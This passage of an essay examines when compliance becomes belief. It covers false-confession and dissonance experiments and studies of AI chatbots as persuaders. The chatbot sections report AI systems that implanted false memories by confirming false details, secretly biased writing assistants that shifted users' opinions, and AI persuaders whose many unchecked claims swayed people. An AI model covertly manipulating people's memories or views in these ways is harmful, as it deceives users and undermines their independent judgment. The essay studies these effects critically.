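The last point matters more for belief than for compliance. Suppose a fast typist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she touched the key. A witness would report seeing her touch it 90 percent of the time if she had, and 5 percent of the time if she had not. The witness's report should raise her estimate to about 82 percent, so she could reasonably believe she touched the key. But if a man thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he killed his mother without knowing it, an equally reliable witness should raise his estimate only to about 1 in 560.

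To believe such an accusation, a suspect would also need a reason to distrust his memory. The police gave Reilly a supposedly infallible test and gave the suspects in Nebraska a theory of repression. Gauger came up with the idea of a blackout himself. In *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, Dolan (2026) reports a related laboratory finding that highly plausible events were much more likely to produce false beliefs, but only if the researchers said the events had happened once.

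Horselenberg and colleagues added a small financial penalty for confessing. They accused 34 women students of crashing a computer by pressing the SHIFT key and told them that signing a confession would cut their fee from $10 to $2. The experimenter herself claimed to have seen it happen, which is closer to a police interrogation than having another student say so. Twenty-seven signed, 14 believed they were responsible and 19 invented details. All of the students faced false evidence, so we can't tell how many would have signed on the accusation alone.

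More students invented details than believed the accusation. Horselenberg and colleagues explain that they defined the two separately, so a student who was not fully convinced that she had touched the key could still make up a story about how it might have happened. They also suggest that their figures were higher than Kassin and Kiechel's because they asked students what could have happened, which a student can answer with a guess, while Kassin and Kiechel asked students to recall what did happen. A detailed confession is therefore weak evidence of belief if the questioner invited the suspect to speculate.

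Other researchers have accused people of deliberate wrongdoing. In experiments by Melissa Russano and colleagues, which Kassin and colleagues describe, a confederate asked some participants for help with a problem they were supposed to solve alone. The experimenter later accused participants of cheating, including those who had not helped. Offering them sympathetic excuses increased confessions among the guilty, and increased them even more among the innocent. This answers the objection that people falsely confess only to accidents. But the participants presumably knew whether they had helped, so the experiments do not show that people come to believe they committed deliberate offenses.

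A bluff can also raise compliance without giving anyone a reason to believe they are guilty. In Jennifer Perillo and Kassin's 2011 version of the key experiment, a quarter of innocent participants confessed after an accusation alone, according to PBS's *Study Offers Disturbing False Confession Insights* (2011). More confessed when the experimenter said that the computer had recorded their keystrokes, without saying what the recording showed. Kassin and colleagues explain that innocent people expect the recording to clear them, so they see less harm in signing now.

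The strongest false evidence in these experiments was video. In *Innocent but Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2009) edited footage of participants in a gambling game to show them taking money from the bank when they had lost. All of the participants confessed, and most came to believe they had done it, though taking money in the wrong round of a game is a plausible mistake.

A meta-analysis from 2023 found that false evidence multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.88, compared with direct questioning. If 20 percent of innocent people would confess under direct questioning, about 42 percent would confess when shown false evidence. The figures for murder suspects may be quite different, because experiments cannot ethically threaten people with prison, which gives innocent people more reason to hold out, or keep them in a room for 16 hours, which gives them more reason to confess.

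Some people are also more vulnerable than others. Gisli Gudjonsson developed separate scales for suggestibility, which includes accepting what a leading question implies, and for compliance, the tendency to go along with requests for some gain. Horselenberg and colleagues found that neither trait predicted who would confess, but their experiment was small. A later meta-analysis found that both traits were strongly associated with false confessions in real cases. In experiments, only suggestibility was associated with them, and much more weakly.

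### Chatbots as interviewers

An interviewer can change what people believe without accusing them of anything. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Anyone who simply answers yes or no leaves the false premise unchallenged, as with Walton's question about cheating on tax returns.

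Some participants answered in a written survey and others in a chat with what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. One version of the chatbot only asked the questions. The other used the language model GPT-4 to comment on each answer, with instructions to confirm the false details. When a participant said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot replied that the answer was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, which could help to identify and catch them. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

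Participants then filled in a questionnaire about the video, and most did so again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that they reported as true.

| Earlier questioning | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

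The chatbot that only asked questions did not differ significantly from the survey, so neither the chat format nor the claim to be a police chatbot seems to have mattered much. The commentary made the difference. People who had chatted with the commenting chatbot reported over three times as many false details on the first day as those who had answered no earlier questions. A week later they reported 1.8 times as many, because the other group was by then reporting more of them. The first questionnaire had also asked that group whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, which may have given them the idea.

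These results are better evidence of belief than a yes given to the chatbot would be, since participants answered on a separate form and most of the effect remained after a week. But they don't show that participants could picture the tattoo, because any answer above the midpoint of a seven-point scale counted as a false memory. Someone told by a police chatbot that the records mentioned a tattoo might have sincerely believed it on that authority, or ticked "yes" because it seemed to be the expected answer.

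Chan and colleagues also report that participants who had used the commenting chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories, with averages of 1.02 and 0.475 on a scale where the least confident false memory scored 1. For an average to fall below 1, the calculation must have included zeros for answers that were not false memories, so this result partly repeats the finding that the chatbot produced more false memories.

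In a second experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false information, and others read a misleading summary. The chatbot produced more false recollections than the summary did. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that people who had talked to the chatbot were also less confident about what they remembered correctly, which had not happened in the robbery experiment. The researchers tested only immediate recall.

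In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied witnesses who use a chatbot to help write their statements. After watching a 36-second video of a robbery, 28 people wrote their accounts with either an ordinary GPT assistant or one that followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. An hour later, those who had used the ordinary assistant judged the intruder more harshly than the others did. This is weak evidence that the assistant changed their opinion, because the groups were small and nobody wrote a statement without AI.

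Chatbots can also help people remember accurately. In Dando and Adam (2025), *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, witnesses to a mock crime remembered more in a later interview with a person if a chatbot had first asked them a short series of systematic questions. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, children were asked friendly questions and then a standard set of questions about a staged event. They recalled the event more accurately when a language model rather than a human had supplied the friendly questions.

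## Experiments on whether saying something leads people to believe it

People who say something only to comply may come to believe it. Some suspects who gave in to the police ended up believing their own confessions, although much of what persuaded them was false evidence. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether saying something can be enough by itself to make a person believe it.

An early result suggested that pressure gets people to say things but makes them less likely to believe them. In doctoral research published in 1953, Kelman had seventh-graders listen to an argument about comic books that went against their opinions, then write essays giving their own views. He strongly encouraged some of them to support the speaker and offered them an attractive, guaranteed reward, while giving the others much more freedom. The first group wrote the most conforming essays, but questionnaires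 from before and after showed that attitudes changed most in the freer group.

This was true even of children in the freer group whose essays did not support the speaker, so they can't have persuaded themselves by writing in favor of his view. Perhaps having to decide what to say made them think about his argument, while the others only had to work out what would earn the reward.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, also pointed out that more children conformed when the reward was larger, so the conformers in each group were different kinds of children. A small reward might attract only those who already found the argument half convincing, while a large one would also attract children who thought it was nonsense. The conformers offered the small reward would then agree with the speaker more, even if writing the essay had changed nobody's mind.

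### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith wanted an experiment in which nearly everyone would say the same false thing for different amounts of money. They had male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of the students that his assistant was unavailable, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. In 1959, $20 was worth more than $200 is today. The supposed next participant, a young woman who worked for the experimenters, said a friend had told her the experiment was boring. Most of the students assured her it was very interesting.

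Each student then spoke to an interviewer, supposedly from a separate study of how the department ran its experiments, who did not know whether anyone had paid him. A control group gave the same interview without having lied. The students answered on scales from −5 to +5:

| Question | No lie | Lied for $1 | Lied for $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
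| Would you like to do a similar experiment? | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The students who lied for $1 rated the tasks as mildly enjoyable, while those who lied for $20 rated them about the same as students who hadn't lied. The differences on the second question were about as large but more likely to be due to chance.

Most people would expect the larger payment to have the larger effect. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicts the opposite. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when two things they know about themselves do not fit together, such as "I thought the tasks were dull" and "I told her they were fun." A good reason for having said it makes the two easier to live with. Festinger and Carlsmith wrote that the total dissonance depends on

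D / (D + C)

where D stands for everything that conflicts with what the person said, and C for everything that supports having said it, including the money. Nobody can measure these quantities, but invented numbers show how the prediction works. If the student's memory of the dull tasks gives D a value of 6, and $1 gives C a value of 2, the result is 6/8, or 0.75. If $20 gives C a value of 12, the result is 6/18, or 0.33.

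The student paid $1 can't take back what he said or easily convince himself that a dollar is a lot of money, but he can decide that the pegs weren't so bad. The student paid $20 has less discomfort to get rid of, so he has less reason to change his mind. The theory therefore predicts the most change when the reward is just large enough to get the student to lie. If it were any smaller, he would refuse and have no lie to reconcile with his opinion.

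Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations to check whether the students paid $1 had instead persuaded themselves by trying harder to be convincing. Raters who did not know what each student had been paid found the $20 students, if anything, slightly more enthusiastic and persuasive.

Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 students, which weakens the experiment. Some had become suspicious, some had refused the job, and two had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. One had demanded her phone number so that he could explain later. They excluded seven of the 27 students offered $1 and four of the 24 offered $20. Students who refused to lie, or immediately confessed, were probably the least likely to convince themselves that the tasks were fun. Excluding more of them from the $1 group would make that group look more persuaded. This is a milder version of the problem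 that Festinger and Carlsmith had found in Kelman's experiment.

### Bem's alternative

The psychologist Daryl Bem thought the result could be explained without discomfort. In *Self-Perception* (1967), he argued that people often work out their own attitudes the way they work out someone else's, by looking at what they do and under what circumstances. Someone who hears a man praise a task for $20 learns little about the task, because most people would do that for $20. If he praises it for $1, he probably liked it. According to Bem, the student draws the same conclusion about himself.

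Bem supported this by describing the experiment to observers and asking them to guess a participant's attitude. They guessed that a student paid $1 had enjoyed the tasks more than one paid $20. The observers had told no lies and had no discomfort to relieve.

In a related experiment, reported in *Inducing Belief in False Confessions* (1966), Bem taught people to answer questions truthfully when one colored light was on and to lie when another was on. He then had them make false statements about which words they had crossed out on a list. They were more likely to believe these statements later if they had made them under the "truth" light. The light gave them a reason to treat what they had said as sincere, even though it gave them no information about the words.

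Dissonance theory and self-perception theory disagree about whether discomfort is necessary for attitude change. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own opinion. Students who expected the pill to make them tense did not change their attitudes, apparently because they blamed it for their discomfort, which favored dissonance theory. Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper later proposed that self-perception explains what happens when people say something close to what they already think, and dissonance explains what happens when they say something they reject. This compromise is sensible, but the experiments were small, with about ten students per condition in the pill experiment and about eight in the later one.

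### The 2024 replication

By then, most researchers had stopped varying the payment. Instead, they asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, and either reminded them that they could refuse or just told them to start. A free choice should have the same effect as a small payment, because neither gives the writer a good outside excuse. In a typical 1983 experiment, Robert Croyle and Cooper had students argue for banning alcohol on campus. Students who had a choice changed their attitudes by 2.4 standard deviations more than those who didn't, but each group had only ten students.

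Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Nearly all of the laboratories asked for arguments in favor of raising tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. Some students could refuse and others received an instruction to write. A third group could refuse too, but had a neutral task, suggesting other policies for the university to look into. At most laboratories, students had also given their opinion of the increase at least a week earlier. These are the averages on scales from 1 to 9:

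| Essay | Felt free to refuse | Support for the increase afterwards | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the increase, by choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| For the increase, as instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Neutral, by choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Writing in favor of the increase changed students' attitudes by about half a point, or 0.31 standard deviations, compared with writing the neutral essay. Having a choice made students feel freer but did not change their attitudes any further. The results were much the same when Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had refused or written something else. Most of the students who wrote in favor of the increase still firmly opposed it after spending up to five minutes arguing for it.

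Some defenders of the theory think the instructed students felt too free for a fair test, since the average rating of their freedom, 4.44, was close to the middle of the scale. Pauer, Linner and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalyzed the data and found that students' attitudes moved toward their essays only if they reported having had a lot of choice. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that this is only a correlation. Students who strongly oppose higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favor of them and be harder to persuade. In nine earlier studies, instructed students had reported more freedom than in this one, yet researchers had interpreted those studies as supporting the theory.

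The earlier evidence is weak in any case, because the studies were small. Sleegers and colleagues examined about a hundred of them and found an average of 17 people per condition. A study would need about 86 per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, and none had that many. The dramatic effects in the literature may therefore mostly reflect luck and the tendency to publish positive results.

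The replication casts doubt on the claim that people change their minds when they lack an excuse for what they said. That claim was also central to Bem's explanation. An essay that someone had to write is weak evidence of their opinion, so his account also predicts that the instructed students would change less. The replication did not test payments, however, and Sleegers and colleagues acknowledge that it does not refute dissonance theory.

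Dissonance might still explain the half-point shift if the inconsistency alone caused discomfort. Students who argued for the increase felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote the neutral essay. But among those who had a choice, the more discomfort they reported, the less they supported the increase afterwards. One might expect the reverse if discomfort had driven the change, though students who had changed their minds may have remembered the writing as less unpleasant.

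A simpler explanation is that the students persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. Irving Janis and Bert King proposed this in the 1950s, after finding that people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their minds more than people who heard the speech or read it aloud from a script. A student who has to list the benefits of higher fees may think of smaller classes, which are a real benefit whether or not he chose to write the essay. The replication can't confirm this explanation because no students read out a prepared essay for comparison. Some of the shift could also be a demand effect, because the students gave their opinions right after writing.

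### Adjusting a message to the listener

People more often shade the truth to suit a listener than argue for something they reject. E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes studied this kind of shading in *"Saying Is Believing"* (1978). Participants read about a man whose behavior could seem either confident or conceited, then described him to someone who supposedly knew him and either liked or disliked him. They described him more kindly to a listener who liked him and more harshly to one who did not.

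Participants who wrote a description of the man later shifted their memories and opinions of him in the same direction as their descriptions. Those who knew what the listener thought but never wrote a description showed no such shift, so the change required putting the opinion into words, not just learning it.

The reason for adjusting the message also matters. In *How Communication Goals Determine When Audience Tuning Biases Memory* (2008), Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues had people adapt their descriptions for different purposes. When people were trying to reach a common understanding with the listener, their memories shifted toward what they had said. People who were complying in the ordinary sense, for money or to satisfy an obvious demand, adapted their descriptions at least as much, but their memories did not shift.

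These experiments used ambiguous descriptions of a stranger, so participants had no earlier opinion to defend. The effect may be weaker in people who already have an opinion.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Many people now write with software that suggests how to continue their sentences. If the suggestions favor one side of an issue, a person can end up arguing for that side without anyone asking them to.

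Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a participant paused, the assistant suggested text, which they could accept word by word.

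Participants who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely in each sentence to argue for its side as people who wrote unaided. Convenience was part of the reason, since the effect was largest among those who finished quickly. But even people who took four to six minutes to write their five sentences were noticeably affected, and participants with the assistant wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

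The survey afterwards is better evidence of what participants believed. Of those who had used the favorable assistant, 45 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. Participants also remembered their opinions from before the task as slightly closer to the assistant's side, which could happen if they had changed their minds without noticing.

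Demand effects probably explain little of this. Only about 14 percent of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, just 30 percent noticed that its suggestions were one-sided. Participants' comments also didn't suggest that they felt obliged to go along with it, so this was not much like giving in to a person. But Jakesch and colleagues had no record of participants' earlier opinions, and they asked for opinions in the same session.

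*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in all, that filled the first of these gaps. Sterling Williams-Ceci led the team, which included Jakesch. In the first experiment, some people wrote about standardized testing in schools with an AI assistant whose suggestions favored it. Their opinions of testing ended up nearly half a point more favorable, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. Reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing had a weaker effect on another group.

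In the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the assistant again moved toward its side, while those who wrote unaided did not move. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

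The failure of the warnings weakens the case for using labels to protect users, but it also helps to show that the new opinions were sincere. Participants who only wanted to give the researchers the expected answer could have taken the warning as a cue to correct themselves, and those who had simply trusted the assistant had a reason to return to their earlier view. By the time they learned about the bias, some participants may have had reasons for their opinion that no longer depended on the assistant. Nobody has yet tested whether the shift lasts for weeks.

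About 30 percent of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. This makes it unlikely that people were just inferring their opinions from words the software had written for them. They may still have put its ideas into their own words or thought about the points it raised.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such an assistant, supports the last possibility. It found that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. Suppose a teacher knows four good things about standardized tests and four bad ones. The assistant suggests three of the good ones, and she agrees with each and soon finishes her essay. When she then answers a survey about the tests, the good points come to mind first, so her overall opinion has shifted even though she wrote nothing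 she disbelieves. The study could not establish that this process causes the shift, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her experiments were not designed to identify the cause either.

Naaman told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that as a precaution he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted the group much better when they first wrote down their answers about the lines, but neither of the later experiments with AI assistants tested whether writing first helps.

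### When agreement becomes belief

The woman who told her brother-in-law that he was probably right about gold gave no reasons for buying it, and she knew why she had agreed. Agreement like this probably won't lead to belief.

Her brother-in-law would have had a better chance if he had asked her to explain the case for gold to her sister. She would have had to find reasons that made sense to her, and she might have remembered some of them the next time prices rose. His chances would have been better still if she had never thought about gold before, or if they had been trying to decide together what to do with her savings. Even then, she would probably have left her money in the bank, since most of the students who argued for higher tuition fees still opposed them minutes later.

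## Experiments on whether chatbots change beliefs or only answers

Researchers have tested persuasive chatbots on tens of thousands of people, nearly always in the same way. A participant rates a view, discusses it with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and rates it again.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a typical experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on scales from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a partner for about 14 minutes and answered the same questions again. A control group talked to ChatGPT about a non-political topic. If the average rating rose from 40 to 53 among people who discussed the policy, and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the effect would be 12 points.

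Effects of roughly this size are common when the subject is a policy. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political topics with 19 language models and moved about 10 points on average. Opinions of presidential candidates seem harder to shift. The researcher David Rand told Scientific American that chatbots moved people by only a couple of points in an experiment on the 2024 American election.

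The control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as regression to the mean, but it doesn't show whether people meant their second answer. Someone who has just spent fifteen minutes hearing the case for a policy may think they are expected to give a higher rating, while a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic would have no reason to think so. Participants don't need to raise their rating out of politeness to the chatbot, because it never sees the rating. But the researchers will see it, just as they would read the anonymous slips in the earlier example.

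### How far participants try to please researchers

The worry about demand effects goes back to the psychologist Martin Orne, who suggested in 1962 that people in experiments try to be "good subjects" by helping to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, doubted that participants in online surveys often give the answers they think the researcher wants. Participants usually see only one version of the material, so they would have to guess what the other versions say before they could tell which answer the researcher wanted. They might also not care, or might enjoy proving the researcher wrong. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the purpose in advance. In one, people read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally,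 and some versions stressed the group's right to free speech. Knowing the purpose did not change the results. Even paying people to give the expected answers changed the results only sometimes.

Economists have reached similar conclusions by deliberately pressuring participants. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this in 11 standard tasks to estimate limits on how far a wish to please could shift answers. The limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, considered a dishonest researcher who pushes an experiment's two groups in opposite directions. Even strong pushing did not eliminate or reverse any of the four effects they tested. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes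 that the potential impact of experimenter demand is limited.

These results may not carry over fully to chatbot experiments. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises the possibility that Mummolo and Peterson found so little sign of participants trying to please researchers because many online participants barely read the instructions. Someone who has typed replies to a chatbot for 14 minutes has been paying attention. They can also guess the study's purpose much more easily, because the same question appears before and after a long argument for one answer.

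Asking the question twice could also make the chatbot seem less persuasive than it is. A participant who remembers answering 30 may stay near 30 to avoid looking fickle, much as Deutsch and Gerard's students stood by the answers they had written down. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, report that an influential earlier study found no bias from asking beforehand. They retested this on six classic experiments with 13,163 American adults and concluded that asking twice is better for most survey experiments. However, those experiments had no conversation between the two questions.

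It seems reasonable to allow for a demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations in a chatbot experiment, and perhaps somewhat more. A demand effect of that size would account for little of the largest reported effects, which are close to a full standard deviation, but much of the smaller ones.

### Asking again months later

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders. The humans included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models changed people's attitudes more than any of these groups, and in a separate experiment they also raised more money for charity than the canvassers. The study also measured how much of the attitude change lasted after a long delay.

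In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. From the experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people answered the same questions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The median was ten months. These are the effects compared with the control group, in percentage points:

| Partner | Right after the conversation | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 |

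The remaining effect of the human persuaders could easily be zero. The AI effect was probably real but small, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain if participants were answering carelessly or telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but we can't tell from it whether participants meant the answers behind the other 11 points when they gave them.

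The 11 points that disappeared may have been sincere, since sincere opinions fade too. Two different scenarios would each leave 1.9 points after ten months. In the first, all 12.9 points were sincere and the effect halved every 3.6 months. In the second, 6 of the points were courtesy and vanished as soon as the survey closed, while the other 6.9 were sincere and halved every 5.4 months.

If everyone was sincere, nearly all of the effect should remain the next day, but if almost half of it was courtesy, only about 7 points should remain. An early follow-up, preferably one that seemed to come from someone else, would therefore be a better test of sincerity than a late one. A late follow-up is more useful for judging whether the change matters.

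Courtesy is also a less likely explanation for the AI's advantage because the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A wish to please their partner should therefore have raised the human and AI figures about equally, but the AI was ahead by 5.6 points at first and by 1.5 points months later.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it for eight hours. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

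So people may have been persuaded by claims they had no time to check. Adeimantus made a similar complaint about Socrates, but Socrates's listeners kept their opinions, while these participants changed theirs, at least on the questionnaire. Some may have felt they ought to give way after failing to answer 37 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that attitudes people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, so the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'. They found no sign of this. About 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the humans', but the human figure is too uncertain for the comparison to show much.

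### Beliefs that lasted longer

An earlier experiment found much less fading. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an older language model. The model responded to each person's own reasons, and belief fell by about 20 percent. The effect had not changed substantially two months later.

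If much of the original drop had been politeness, reported belief should have risen again after the conversation. Participants could have repeated a polite answer to the same researchers two months later, but only by remembering roughly where they had put the slider. The lasting drop is therefore fairly good evidence that most of the change was sincere.

Timing alone doesn't explain the difference from the policy experiments. If the effect halved every 3.6 months, as in the first of the two invented explanations, about a third of it would have disappeared within two months. Perhaps people who have learned why a flag appeared to wave on the moon rarely hear a rebuttal, whereas people who follow the news keep hearing arguments about taxes.

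Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that changes in moral judgments can last too. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that argued for a harsher or more lenient view. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, ratings of the acts the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 before the chat to 7.0 after it, and were 6.8 at the two-week follow-up.

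Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for harshness when it was below, so it pushed ratings toward the middle, where they tend to drift anyway. Participants' ratings of other acts that they did not discuss in moral terms barely changed, but those had started near the middle of the scale, where ratings drift little. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

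They also contrast their result with ordinary conformity, citing research in which conformity faded within about three days. The comparison is a little unfair, because people in the conformity experiment with the faces saw only a number presented as the group's opinion. The chatbot gave reasons, which people can remember after they have forgotten who gave them.

A lasting opinion may still depend on its source, so Kelman also looked at whether people extended a new view to other issues. Rani, Danry and colleagues came close to testing this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2026). For a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed them with an AI that presented evidence. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent with its help, but their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth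 week than at the start.

These participants may have sincerely believed what the AI told them about each item, but they did not learn to reach the same conclusions themselves. Taking a reliable adviser's word is reasonable, as people do with doctors. The size of the decline is uncertain because each person judged only a few new items per session.

### Taking away the evidence

Researchers can test whether people agree with a chatbot only out of courtesy by waiting to see if the change in their answers lasts, but this is slow. They can also keep the social pressure in the conversation and remove whatever might convince a person who was thinking about the question. Costello, Pennycook and Rand did this in *Just the Facts* (2026), which repeated their experiment on conspiracy theories in eight versions with 1,290 people. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, starting at about 82 on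 average.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI tried to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gave much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rated their belief before describing their evidence | 10.3 |
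| AI used no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. In that version, the AI still told participants the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. It often asked them to think about people affected by the events, such as victims of the September 11 attacks and first responders.

Belief fell by only about a third as much in this group, although its participants knew as well as anyone which way the AI was trying to move them. If people had lowered their ratings mainly to be agreeable, this group should have done so too, perhaps more readily, because the AI had appealed to their sympathy. In a second experiment with 903 people, those who chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, still lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. Courtesy therefore probably accounts for no more than two or three points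 of the standard effect.

The second experiment makes one objection to this conclusion less plausible. The objection is that evidence could increase the pressure to concede as well as the reason to believe, because people may find facts they can't answer harder to dismiss than an appeal to feeling. In the experiment, some participants read a single message that the AI had written for them and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation, even though they had no conversation to end and no one waiting for their answer.

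The version in which participants knew the AI's aim is a more direct test for demand effects. If they had been trying to give the researchers the answer they wanted, knowing the aim should have made belief fall further, but it fell slightly less. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found in an experiment with 1,500 people that disclosing the persuasive aim reduced persuasion, which is also the opposite of what a wish to please would produce.

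Costello and colleagues also asked participants to explain their answers. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers asked what participants had found persuasive and so assumed that something had persuaded them. Some participants evidently lowered their ratings with reservations. Among those whose rating had dropped by 20 points or less, 22 percent criticized the AI in their explanation, compared with 6 percent of those whose rating had dropped by more.

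Most participants still believed the theory afterwards. After the standard conversation, the average rating was about 70, and only 16.5 percent of those who had begun on the "true" side of the scale finished on the "false" side. Many participants, like the hiker, had given the other side some weight without being convinced. A rating scale lets people report this partial change, so it is a better measure than asking whether they now agree. Someone who went from 85 to 70 but could answer only "yes" or "no" would have to either overstate the change or hide it.

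### Whether it matters who is arguing

People might also lower their ratings because they defer to an AI they regard as neutral and well informed. Esther Boissin and colleagues tested this in 2025 by leading some participants to believe that the AI was a human expert. Costello and colleagues report that belief in conspiracy theories fell by a similar amount either way. In PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin said that many theories predict the opposite, because they hold that people filter information according to who they think is speaking.

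The result suggests that most of the effect comes from the arguments. It doesn't entirely rule out social influence, because people may defer more to an AI but be more polite to a person, and these two effects could cancel out. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with unusually low trust lowered their ratings by around 11 points more than the control group.

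*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and his coauthor Jung had participants discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some participants thought they were talking to another participant, and others knew they were talking to an AI. A language model wrote all of the replies and argued against the opinion each participant gave at the start. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more than the others.

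The reason given was that participants thought an AI could not be persuaded, either because it had no real opinions or because someone had programmed them in, so arguing with it seemed pointless. The difference shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could change its mind, or asked them to try to persuade their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they could not answer.

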